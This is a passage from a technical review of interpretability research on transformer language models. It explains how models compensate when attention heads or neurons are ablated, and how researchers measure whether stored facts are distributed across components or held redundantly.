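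A separate test of comprehension and repetition, with 15 short questions, measured recovery more clearly. The intact models answered a median of 8.5 questions correctly, and the lesioned models 4. Restoring all the heads raised the median to 8, while restoring only the most helpful single head tested raised it to 5.5. Repairing most of this damage therefore usually required restoring many heads together.

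The search aimed to produce disordered storytelling and chose heads for their effect on stories and sandwich recipes, but lesioning them also affected answers about facts. In the two Llama-2 models, accuracy on world history questions fell from about 70% to between 20 and 27%, roughly what guessing would give. The lesions left every MLP in place. The heads may do something the model needs for reading or answering any question, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they store world history.

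Testing every combination of heads is rarely practical. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form about 524,000 pairs and 178 million groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the main heads first, then scores each remaining head by how much its effect grows. In a test on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, this score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model did so only 60% of the time, little better than chance. However, the test favours the new score, because Wang and colleagues originally identified those eight heads by their direct effects after the name movers were removed.

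## Explanations of self-repair: new activity or released opposition

A later component can make up for an ablated one by starting to add to the answer's logit or, if it was lowering that logit, by lowering it less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. In both, one part outputs $x$, a second part responds to it, and deleting the first part leaves the total unchanged. In one network, the second part outputs nothing until the first part is deleted, and then outputs $x$ itself. In the other, the second part cancels whatever the first part outputs, so the total is always zero.

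A component that begins to supply "Italy" must get it from the residual stream or from its own weights. But a component can subtract less from "Italy" without having the fact, so self-repair through released opposition is not evidence that the fact is redundant.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text, where earlier work had used narrow tasks or ablated whole layers. They define it as

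$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. The head described earlier contributed 0.5, and removing it lowered the logit by only 0.2, which gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They resample-ablated heads one at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its training data. Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so they compared models by averaging over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair followed the ablation of many heads in the later layers, so it isn't limited to prompts about names or to the loss of a whole layer.

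The repair was usually partial, and it varied greatly. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and more than make up for the damage on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that barely predicted the effect of removing them. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any simple rule, such as a fixed percentage, describes the process.

### Normalization

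Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia models run the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. The normalization alone must have made up for part of the removed head's effect.

The effect follows from the formula for a logit. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $w$ the answer's output direction and $\sigma$ the normalization factor, so that the logit is $r \cdot w / \sigma$. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by some vector $\delta$ and the factor to $\sigma'$. The head's direct effect changes by $\Delta\text{DE} = \delta \cdot w / \sigma$, and the new logit is

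$$\frac{(r+\delta)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

Subtracting the old logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ gives

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, more than a third of what the head contributed. A tiny change in $\sigma$ matters because it rescales the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's share.

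The factor $\sigma$ usually falls because a head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, $\sigma$ fell on 91% of the high-effect tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's output had been adding to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding $\sigma$ fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

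Normalization can't restore lost information. It multiplies the gap between any two logits by the same factor, so it favors "Italy" over "Spain" only if "Italy" still has the higher logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, because a few extreme values otherwise dominated the average. The same average could therefore arise if normalization fully made up for the head on 30% of the tokens and did nothing on the rest. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although their introduction presents it as a share of *self-repair*.

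### Neurons and heads that subtract less

Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by adding $-0.7x$, so together they contribute $0.3x$. If an experimenter deletes the early component, the later one stops adding $-0.7x$, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect was $x$, so the formula gives $0.7x$ of self-repair, although no component does anything new. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

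In the study of the Hydra effect, the late MLP layers responded in this way. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the response to a few neurons. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt. When the researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.

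Anti-erasure is only part of what happens in these layers. Roughly 40% of the neurons changed their contribution a little, and many of these changes cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest repairing neuron had typically been lowering the logit before the ablation, so most of the other repairing neurons don't fit the anti-erasure pattern.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe an attention head that behaves similarly. It is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the name-copying task of Wang and colleagues. Given "All's fair in love and", the process has three steps:

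1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. The head picks up this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which improves the chances of "war".

The head's weights show that it can do this for most words. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppress tokens that the model was already predicting. On ordinary text, this suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

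In the name task, the name-mover heads predict the right name and the head suppresses that prediction. When the experimenters ablate the name movers, the head has much less to suppress. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

Backup heads make up for some of the loss in a different way. When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both responses, so the suppressing heads subtract less and the backup heads copy the name themselves. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what inhibits the backup heads in an intact run. The prediction itself does not seem to be the cause, since removing the name's output direction from the signal made little difference to most of them.

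### Varying the dose

A deletion compares only two states of a network, so it can't show whether a component switches on when another fails or responds gradually to how much of the signal is left. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the signal in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights to judge statements as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute, such as "The Colosseum is in Italy" and "The Colosseum is in Spain". In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They call these neurons the core.

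Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The experimenters set it to

$$\frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's value. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on the partner statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it has the value halfway between these two.

At each dose they measured how much later units contribute to the original verdict. A unit here is a neuron, or a single direction in the output of an attention head or MLP layer. The experimenters gave the unit the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the opposite dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they describe this contribution with a straight line:

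$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant, own, is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither verdict. The slope, $\gamma$, is the unit's response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For example, take an invented counterweight with own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −3:

| Dose $\lambda$ | State of the core | Unit's contribution |
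|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −2 |
| 0.5 | Weakened | −0.5 |
| 0 | Neutral | 1 |
| −1 | Partner's value | 4 |

The unit reduces the right verdict's lead by 2 in the intact network and increases it by 1 when the core is neutral. The same two numbers produce every row, though someone who looked only at these two states might conclude that the unit had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it. A unit that really switched on after a failure would stay near −2 for a while and then rise sharply.

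Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 later units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio depends on how they chose the units, so it may not hold for the whole network.

These 68 units passed a test of their slopes, but that test does not show that their responses are linear. To check this, the researchers fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points did better, and the responses levelled off beyond −1. The "law" is therefore an approximation, but it is good evidence against a sudden switch.

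The size of a unit's response can also be partly predicted from its weights. Units whose input weights line up with the core's output direction tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays.

In GPT-2 small, on the name task, seven of the ten later heads fitted the law, including five backup heads. All seven had negative slopes, and the copy-suppression head's slope was about seven times as steep as the next steepest.

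Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. This goes too far if "opposition" means lowering the answer's logit, because a unit can have a negative slope and still raise that logit in the intact network. If own were 3 and $\gamma$ were −1, the unit would contribute 2 normally and 3 with a neutral core, so it would raise the logit in both cases, and by more after the damage. One attention-head direction in Mistral behaves like this, contributing about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 with a neutral core. Backup heads that already copy names in an intact run can have negative slopes for the same reason.

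A more modest conclusion that fits both kinds of unit is that the core's signal lowers their contributions in the intact network, and that weakening the signal lets them rise. This rise means less opposition from some units and more support from others.

Differences in dose may also partly explain why self-repair looks so noisy. The replacement value in a standard ablation corresponds to different doses on different prompts. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation of one name mover, 40% of the prompt pairs had doses below −1 or above 1, where the law may not hold.

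### Opposition between neighbouring layers

If self-repair depends on standing opposition, undamaged networks should show signs of that opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what each layer adds to the residual stream during ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between the two averaged about −0.2, whereas independent random directions would average zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other like this.

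To test whether a layer's output causes the next layer's response, they changed the strength of that output before it reached the next layer. The opposition grew when they doubled the output and shrank when they reduced it, almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer could even write in the direction of the missing output, most strongly in early layers. The counterweight in the table above follows the same pattern.

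Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels some directions in its input almost completely and strengthens others. They suggest that each layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly.

Their results show that opposition is common in intact models, but not how much of the self-repair in factual recall it explains. They compared whole layer outputs, most of which may be unrelated to the logit of a particular answer. Removing an entire layer's output also gives the next layer an input it would never normally receive.

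### Two estimates for normalization

In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in a unit's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% measures something different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Rushing and Nanda measure how rescaling changes the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measure how it changes the contribution of one later unit. With $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, but a contribution of −2 falls by only 0.04, to −2.04. In half the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalization would have moved the unit's contribution in the opposite direction from the change they observed.

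The interventions differ too. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues instead replace the core's activation with its value on another statement, which leaves a signal in place and need not shorten the vector. They say their result does not apply to deletions.

Differences in tasks and models may also widen the gap. Rushing and Nanda averaged over many heads on ordinary text, whereas the 4.5% is the highest value among three hand-picked units on true-or-false questions, measured at a dose far outside the natural range. At the partner's normal value, the highest share was 0.6%. Normalization therefore explains almost none of the counterweights' response, but it does contribute to repair in studies that delete components.

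### Repair shrinks in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures released suppression, backup and normalization together, and compares them across model sizes. It uses the name task, and the damaged components are retrieval heads, which find the right name in the prompt and copy it. The accounting is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads, and $H$ is the remaining fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one in the output. $R$ is the part that copy-suppression heads restore by subtracting less, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. The equation holds by definition, so only the sizes of the terms are informative.

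In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Backup supplied 0.51 logits and released suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The backup figure may include more released opposition, because $B$ also counts any MLPs and other heads that subtract less after the ablation.

The size comparison uses six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million weights ended about 0.05 logits above its starting point, while the model with 12 billion weights ended 0.38 logits below its own.

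Much of the difference comes from how much suppression there is to release. In the smallest model, the copy-suppression heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, and releasing that suppression made up for 73% of the deficit. In the largest, they reduce it by only 0.2 logits, and the release made up for little more than 10%.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged retrieval heads in each model and then held selected heads at their normal output to see what happens when later heads can't respond. A negative number means the model did better than before the damage.

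| Model | Deficit | Harm | Harm with backup heads held | Harm with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-1B, one backup head supplied nearly all the positive response among the attention heads. Holding that head fixed made little difference, but holding the suppression heads fixed as well brought back the full loss. The suppression heads had presumably compensated for the missing backup by suppressing less. An experimenter who blocks only one form of repair could therefore wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

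The largest model still has useful backup. Blocking it raised the harm by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07. The backup set grew from 1 head in Pythia-1B to 34 in Pythia-12B, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* suggests, as an untested explanation, that the responses of so many heads may partly cancel each other.

Self-repair also occurs when the damage is in the weights themselves. Crudely rounding the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits reduced those heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. With more careful rounding, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. Someone who alters a small model's weights and sees little change in its answers might therefore underestimate the damage.

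None of this directly concerns stored facts, because the prompt in the name task already contains the right name. Researchers have yet to test whether the repair of factual recall also shrinks as models grow. McGrath and colleagues found repair of about 70% on factual prompts in a model with 7 billion weights, while Pythia-6.9B made up for about a third of the damage in the name task. These figures don't settle the question, because the two studies used different models and ablated different components.

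### Why would a network repair itself?

No one ablates a network's components in normal use, so weights that only protect against ablation would be wasted. Researchers have proposed several explanations for self-repair.

The Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout, so dropout, which would be the simplest explanation of self-repair, is not required for it. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Opposition between neighbouring layers shows the reverse of the pattern that dropout would explain, as it is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, the two families in the comparison that use dropout.

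*Damage during training* could have a similar effect. McGrath and colleagues speculate, without offering evidence, that training steps occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without it. A direct test would find such breakages in a training run and check whether backup grows after them.

*Iterative inference* is the idea that each layer treats the residual stream as a provisional answer and reduces the remaining error. If one head fails to copy a name, the error remains, and a later head with the same ability can correct it. Rushing and Nanda report some evidence for this. When they gave backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. They also fed the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input, and its direct effect fell in proportion, as if the output signalled that no further correction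 was needed.

They also list evidence against the idea. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to get repaired. Some tasks depend on a chain of specialized heads that later layers could not easily repeat. In factual recall, iterative inference would most naturally apply to the last step, where several heads can read "Italy" from the subject's position. It is less clear how later layers would redo the work of the early MLPs that first add "Italy" to the residual stream.

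*Calibration* offers a reason for a model to have components that routinely oppose its leading prediction. Training penalizes a model heavily for being confident and wrong, so a component that weakens the leading prediction can be useful. In GPT-2 small, removing the direct effect of the copy-suppression head changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Self-repair would then be a side effect, because such a component has less to suppress when an ablation has already weakened the leading prediction.

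McDougall and colleagues caution that the head may have developed to correct careless copying, with better calibration as a by-product. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* has related evidence from the name task. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, the lead peaks at the output, which could explain why they have less suppression to release. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the mid-layer overshoot, but the researchers did not manipulate either to test for causation. The overshoot also disappears when they compare the right name with the average of all other tokens.

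The best-supported explanation for released suppression is that it is a side effect of calibration or of correcting copies, because the suppressing heads have been shown to do this in undamaged models. Normalization needs no special explanation because it follows from the arithmetic. Backup heads are harder to explain in either of these ways because they add to the right answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected backup heads but left it in place everywhere else, and on average the backup heads did not compensate. Their compensation seems to require wider changes in the computation than the loss of that one direct input, which is compatible with iterative inference.

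## Measuring how distributed and how redundant a fact is

Researchers measure how distributed or redundant a fact is by removing or keeping whole groups of components, because the rest of a network can make up for a single missing component. Some measures take less compute because they use only the activity in a run of the intact network, but a component can be active even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

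### Four components, three wirings

Suppose four components, A, B, C and D, support the answer "Italy". For any group $S$ of these components, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model answers "Italy" when only the components in $S$ are intact, and 0 if it doesn't. In an AND network, the model needs all four. In an OR network, any one is enough. In a threshold network, each intact component adds 1 to the logit of "Italy" while the logit of "Spain" stays at 2.5, so any three are enough.

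| | AND | OR | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals that lose the answer | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pair removals that lose the answer | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Size of smallest group whose removal loses the answer | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Size of smallest group that is enough | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Number of groups of that size that are enough | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Most such groups with no component in common | 1 | 4 | 1 |

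Single ablation makes every component of the OR network look unimportant, although the model needs at least one of them to produce the answer. Removing pairs corrects this mistake for the threshold network but not for the OR network, where the two remaining components can still produce the answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives an example from the name-copying task in GPT-2. Three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so someone testing them one at a time would have dismissed all three. Removing any two, or all three, lowered accuracy to about 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so the damaged model tended to favour the wrong name.

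A score for pairwise interaction makes such comparisons precise. If $\Delta(R)$ is the loss of performance after an intervention on group $R$, then

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

Let $\Delta$ be 1 when the model loses the answer and 0 otherwise. The score is then −1 in the AND network, 0 in the OR network and 1 in the threshold network. A positive score means that each of the two components can compensate for the loss of the other. A score of zero may mean that the two act independently or that further backups remain, as in the OR network. The score for the threshold network also drops to zero if $\Delta$ measures the drop in the logit instead, because removing two components lowers the logit exactly twice as much as removing one.

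Yavuz calculated this score, using the right answer's lead, for groups of 12 neurons that could change answers to two-step questions. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the chosen cutoff, yet many groups contained two separate subsets that could each change the answer. Nearly additive contributions can therefore produce several sufficient subsets without any dedicated backup, provided the total only has to cross a threshold.

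Chen and colleagues sorted connections in GPT-2 small into gates, then checked the sorting by comparing the harm from removing one input with the harm from removing two. Removing two inputs of an AND gate did about as much harm as removing one. Removing one input of an OR gate did little harm. Removing a second input from an ADDER gate added substantially to the harm. The inputs of an OR gate almost always had the same function, as one would expect if they back each other up.

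### Sufficient and necessary sets

Call a set $S$ *sufficient* if $v(S) = 1$. Call a set $R$ *necessary* if the model loses the answer without it, so that $v(N \setminus R) = 0$, where $N$ contains all the components. The sizes of the smallest such sets are

$$d = \min\{|S| : v(S) = 1\}, \qquad r = \min\{|R| : v(N \setminus R) = 0\}$$

The first, $d$, measures how distributed the fact is, because recall requires at least $d$ components. The second, $r$, measures redundancy, because the answer survives the removal of any $r-1$ components. A stricter measure of redundancy counts sufficient sets that share no components. The threshold network has four sufficient sets of three components, but any two of them share two components, so the stricter count is one.

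Every sufficient set must share a member with every necessary set, because otherwise removing the necessary set would leave a sufficient one in place. If repeated searches find non-overlapping necessary sets, that is therefore evidence that the fact is distributed, since three such sets mean that $d$ is at least 3. Non-overlapping sufficient sets are evidence that the fact is redundant, since three of them mean that $r$ is at least 3. This reasoning assumes that adding a component never hurts the answer, which isn't true of heads that suppress it.

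### Knowledge-critical subnetworks

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched GPT-2 models for sets of individual weights needed to predict particular facts. Each search targeted 11 to 40 related statements of the form "A house is a building". They trained a mask that marks weights in the upper half of the network for deletion. The training aimed to make the model's predictions for the target statements as close to uniform as possible, preserve its predictions for other statements and ordinary text, and delete few weights.

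Perplexity rises as the model gives the right word less probability, so it can measure the damage from deleting weights. In GPT-2 small, deleting 1.4% of the eligible weights raised the average perplexity on one group of target statements from 162 to 753, while deleting the same number of random weights raised it by only 24. Perplexity on other statements and ordinary text hardly changed. But even before the deletion, the right word ranked about 45th on average, so the model often had only a weak preference for it and could not have stated the fact.

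When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points, the sets they found shared only 3 to 4% of their weights. Deleting one set raised perplexity by 379 on average, and deleting three together raised it by 1,984. If the sets had been backup copies, deleting one would have done little. The result is therefore better evidence that the knowledge is distributed than that it is redundant, since the model depends on weights in several nearly separate sets. No single set contained everything that supported the right words, because deleting all three did more damage than deleting one. However, deleting all three also raised perplexity on other statements by 45, so the larger deletion was less precise.

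Deleting weights could also lower the right word's probability without changing the stored association, if those weights suppress competing words. The comparison with random weights rules out general damage but not this possibility.

Bayazit and colleagues also deleted weights critical to facts behind a set of common-sense questions, then retrained the model on other questions. When they retrained only the output layer, accuracy on the affected questions was close to chance and 14 percentage points lower than that of an intact model given the same training. With two more extensive forms of retraining, the gap was about 4 points. The rest of the network had evidently kept, or could relearn, much of what the questions required.

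### Counting separate sufficient sets

One can count alternatives by finding a sufficient set, penalizing its members and searching again. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used this method on the name task and found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, though that is about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. Twenty circuits found this way had just 11 connections in common.

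For stored facts, the closest equivalent is the search for alternative paths by Hochman and colleagues, which gives only a lower bound.

### Removal curves and degenerate knowledge neurons

A removal curve shows how performance changes as more components go. Averaged over all groups of $k$ components, it is

$$A(k) = \text{average of } v(N \setminus R) \text{ over all } R \text{ with } |R| = k$$

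As $k$ goes from 0 to 4, the curve is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the AND network, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 for the OR network and 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the threshold network. A late, sudden drop suggests redundancy. But the threshold network's answer also stays the same after the first removal, even though its logit falls with every removal, so it helps to plot the logit as well.

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used removal curves to study what they call degenerate knowledge neurons, which are different sets of MLP neurons that can each express the same fact. In biology, "degenerate" describes different structures that can do the same job while also doing other jobs. Each set of neurons likewise helps to store other facts, so the sets are not pure copies.

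The method has three steps:

1. Use an existing attribution method to pick out neurons linked to a fact.
2. Group the neurons that have strong connections to each other. The distance between neurons in adjacent layers is 1 divided by the size of the weight between them.
3. Keep the groups that can each give the right answer a high enough probability when active.

Chen, Cao and colleagues then suppressed the groups for each fact one after another in GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B. The answer's probability generally fell by less than 20% while at least one group remained, and by about 40 to 60% once they had suppressed every group. This resembles an OR network, but around half of the original probability remained even then, so other components must also support the answer.

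They summarize the sudden drop in one number:

$$\text{GCR} = \frac{|\text{final drop} - \text{mean of earlier drops}|}{\text{standard deviation of earlier drops}}$$

The score averaged 26.8 in GPT-2, compared with 8.7 for the best alternative way of grouping neurons. In Llama-2, the averages were 11.6 and 10.5. These averages are hard to interpret, and the curves themselves are better evidence. The score divides by the standard deviation of the earlier drops, so it becomes very large when those drops are nearly equal. With only two groups there is no standard deviation, so the score is just the difference between the drops, but the averages combine these differences with the ratios.

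### Shapley shares

Instead of asking whether a component is necessary, one can calculate its average contribution across all combinations of the others. This is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For $n$ components it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as adding the components to an empty network in every possible order and averaging the change that component $i$ makes when it is added. A component produces the answer only when it is added first in the OR network, third in the threshold network, and last in the AND network. It takes each of these positions in a quarter of the orders, so every component has a share of 1/4 in all three networks.

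Shapley shares therefore correct the worst error of single ablation, which gives every component of the OR network a score of zero. But they can't distinguish a fact that needs all four components from a fact that any one of the four can supply. Any summary of the shares has the same limit, including the entropy-based index of distributed computation in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025). The index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more components share the work.

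Dixit and colleagues calculated such shares for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative MLPs, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. A routing network decides which experts process each token. For questions about the capitals of 20 countries, experts in the first and last layers contributed most, and those in the middle layers contributed very little. The middle layers mattered much more for arithmetic.

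One expert in an early layer was important for every task. Removing it cut average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, whereas removing the seven other experts in that layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundancy. It could also mean that these tasks hardly use the other seven. Removing them together with the important expert would test this.

### Concentration of activity

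Activity is much cheaper to measure, since one run of the model is enough. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ at a chosen token, and let $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$ be its share of the total squared activity. The inverse participation ratio and the entropy are

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low entropy. The reciprocal, 1/IPR, is an effective number of active neurons. It is 4 for four equally active neurons and 1.7 for four neurons with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1.

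Neither formula includes the answer, so neither can show which neurons the answer depends on. If all four components are equally active, the AND and OR networks have the same IPR and entropy. The formulas also measure activity in a single run, not how the fact is stored.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested these measures on four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Brzezinka prompted the models to identify famous, obscure and invented people and places, and measured MLP activity at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. In each model, the better of the two measures distinguished famous athletes from invented ones with a score between 0.946 and 0.984, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so it doesn't show whether famous names produce more or less concentrated activity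 than invented ones.

By contrast, the models' factual knowledge increased with size. From smallest to largest, the models answered correctly every time for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, according to a strict judge. The smallest model's activity distinguished famous names almost perfectly, even though the model failed at least once on every athlete. Brzezinka concludes that the measures track familiarity with a name, not the reliability of the facts.

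The results for particular layers also depend on how the calculation treats extreme activations. In one layer of the smallest model, limiting the largest 5% of activations instead of the largest 1% lowered the entropy score from about 0.94 to 0.51.

### The unit of analysis

A fact can look concentrated or spread out depending on the unit. Suppose four neurons always fire together, each with activation 0.5. The effective number is 4 if we count neurons but 1 if we count directions, because the activity lies along the single direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A ROME edit also looks different depending on the unit. It adds a matrix with only one singular direction, which links one input pattern to one output pattern, yet it changes nearly every weight. Similarly, the paths of five to seven layers found by Hochman and colleagues would be very long if counted in neurons.

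*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao et al., 2025) compares neurons with features in two Gemma-2 models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Removing the most active feature from the residual stream after an MLP lowered the answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. Removing all the selected features lowered it by about 85%, compared with about 45% for the selected neurons.

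This is evidence that directions are a better unit than neurons for finding what an answer depends on, but it doesn't show that a fact is *stored* in a few features. The residual stream contains everything that lower layers have added, whereas a neuron contributes only its own output. When the experimenters removed a feature, they also replaced the original vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may account for part of the effect.

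Bayazit and colleagues found a similar difference between weights and neurons, as expected from superposition. When their masks removed whole neurons instead of single weights, perplexity on other statements rose by 22, compared with 8 for random neurons. The sets of neurons found by different searches also overlapped more than the sets of weights did, at 34 to 44%.

### The type of ablation and the measure of success

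The same components can look important under one type of ablation and irrelevant under another, as happened when Yavuz studied capital-city neurons with zero and resample ablation.

Choosing between noising and denoising creates a similar problem. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising detects it, an OR gate if only denoising does, and an ADDER gate if both do. A greedy search found about equal numbers of the three types, while searches with trained masks found far more ADDER connections. The measured proportion of redundant connections therefore depends partly on the search method and is not a fixed property of the model.

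The results depend just as much on how success is defined. For the capital-city questions, Yavuz first counted a set of neurons as effective if it removed at least half of the right answer's lead, and none of the 4,096 subsets qualified. When the requirement was instead half of the whole group's effect, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets. Counting only whether the top answer changes makes an answer with a small lead seem fragile and an answer with a large lead seem redundant.

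### The wording of the question

A set of components that is necessary for one prompt may not be necessary for another prompt about the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that some facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons and proposed that the neurons involved depend on the query.

The sets found by Bayazit and colleagues raised perplexity on 20 other wordings by 492 to 916. This was an increase of only about 15 to 28%, because the starting perplexity on those wordings averaged 3,231. On the wording used in the search, perplexity more than quadrupled. The researchers still treat the smaller increase as confirmation.

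Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, made the format of the question part of the search. For each combination of a fact and a format, such as an open question or a true-or-false judgement, they looked for a small set of heads and neurons that met three conditions:

- *Necessary:* zeroing the set should reduce the right answer's probability to chance.
- *Sufficient:* copying the set's activations into a prompt with the subject's name blanked out should restore the answer.
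- *Specific:* neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

For countries' official languages in OLMo-2 7B, zeroing these sets cut accuracy on the target combination by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the other combinations changed by no more than 8%. Copying the activations recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the name.

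This is good evidence that each format relies partly on its own components. It doesn't rule out a shared store, because the search penalizes any component that matters for the same fact in several formats. The copied activations may also carry information that other components retrieved.

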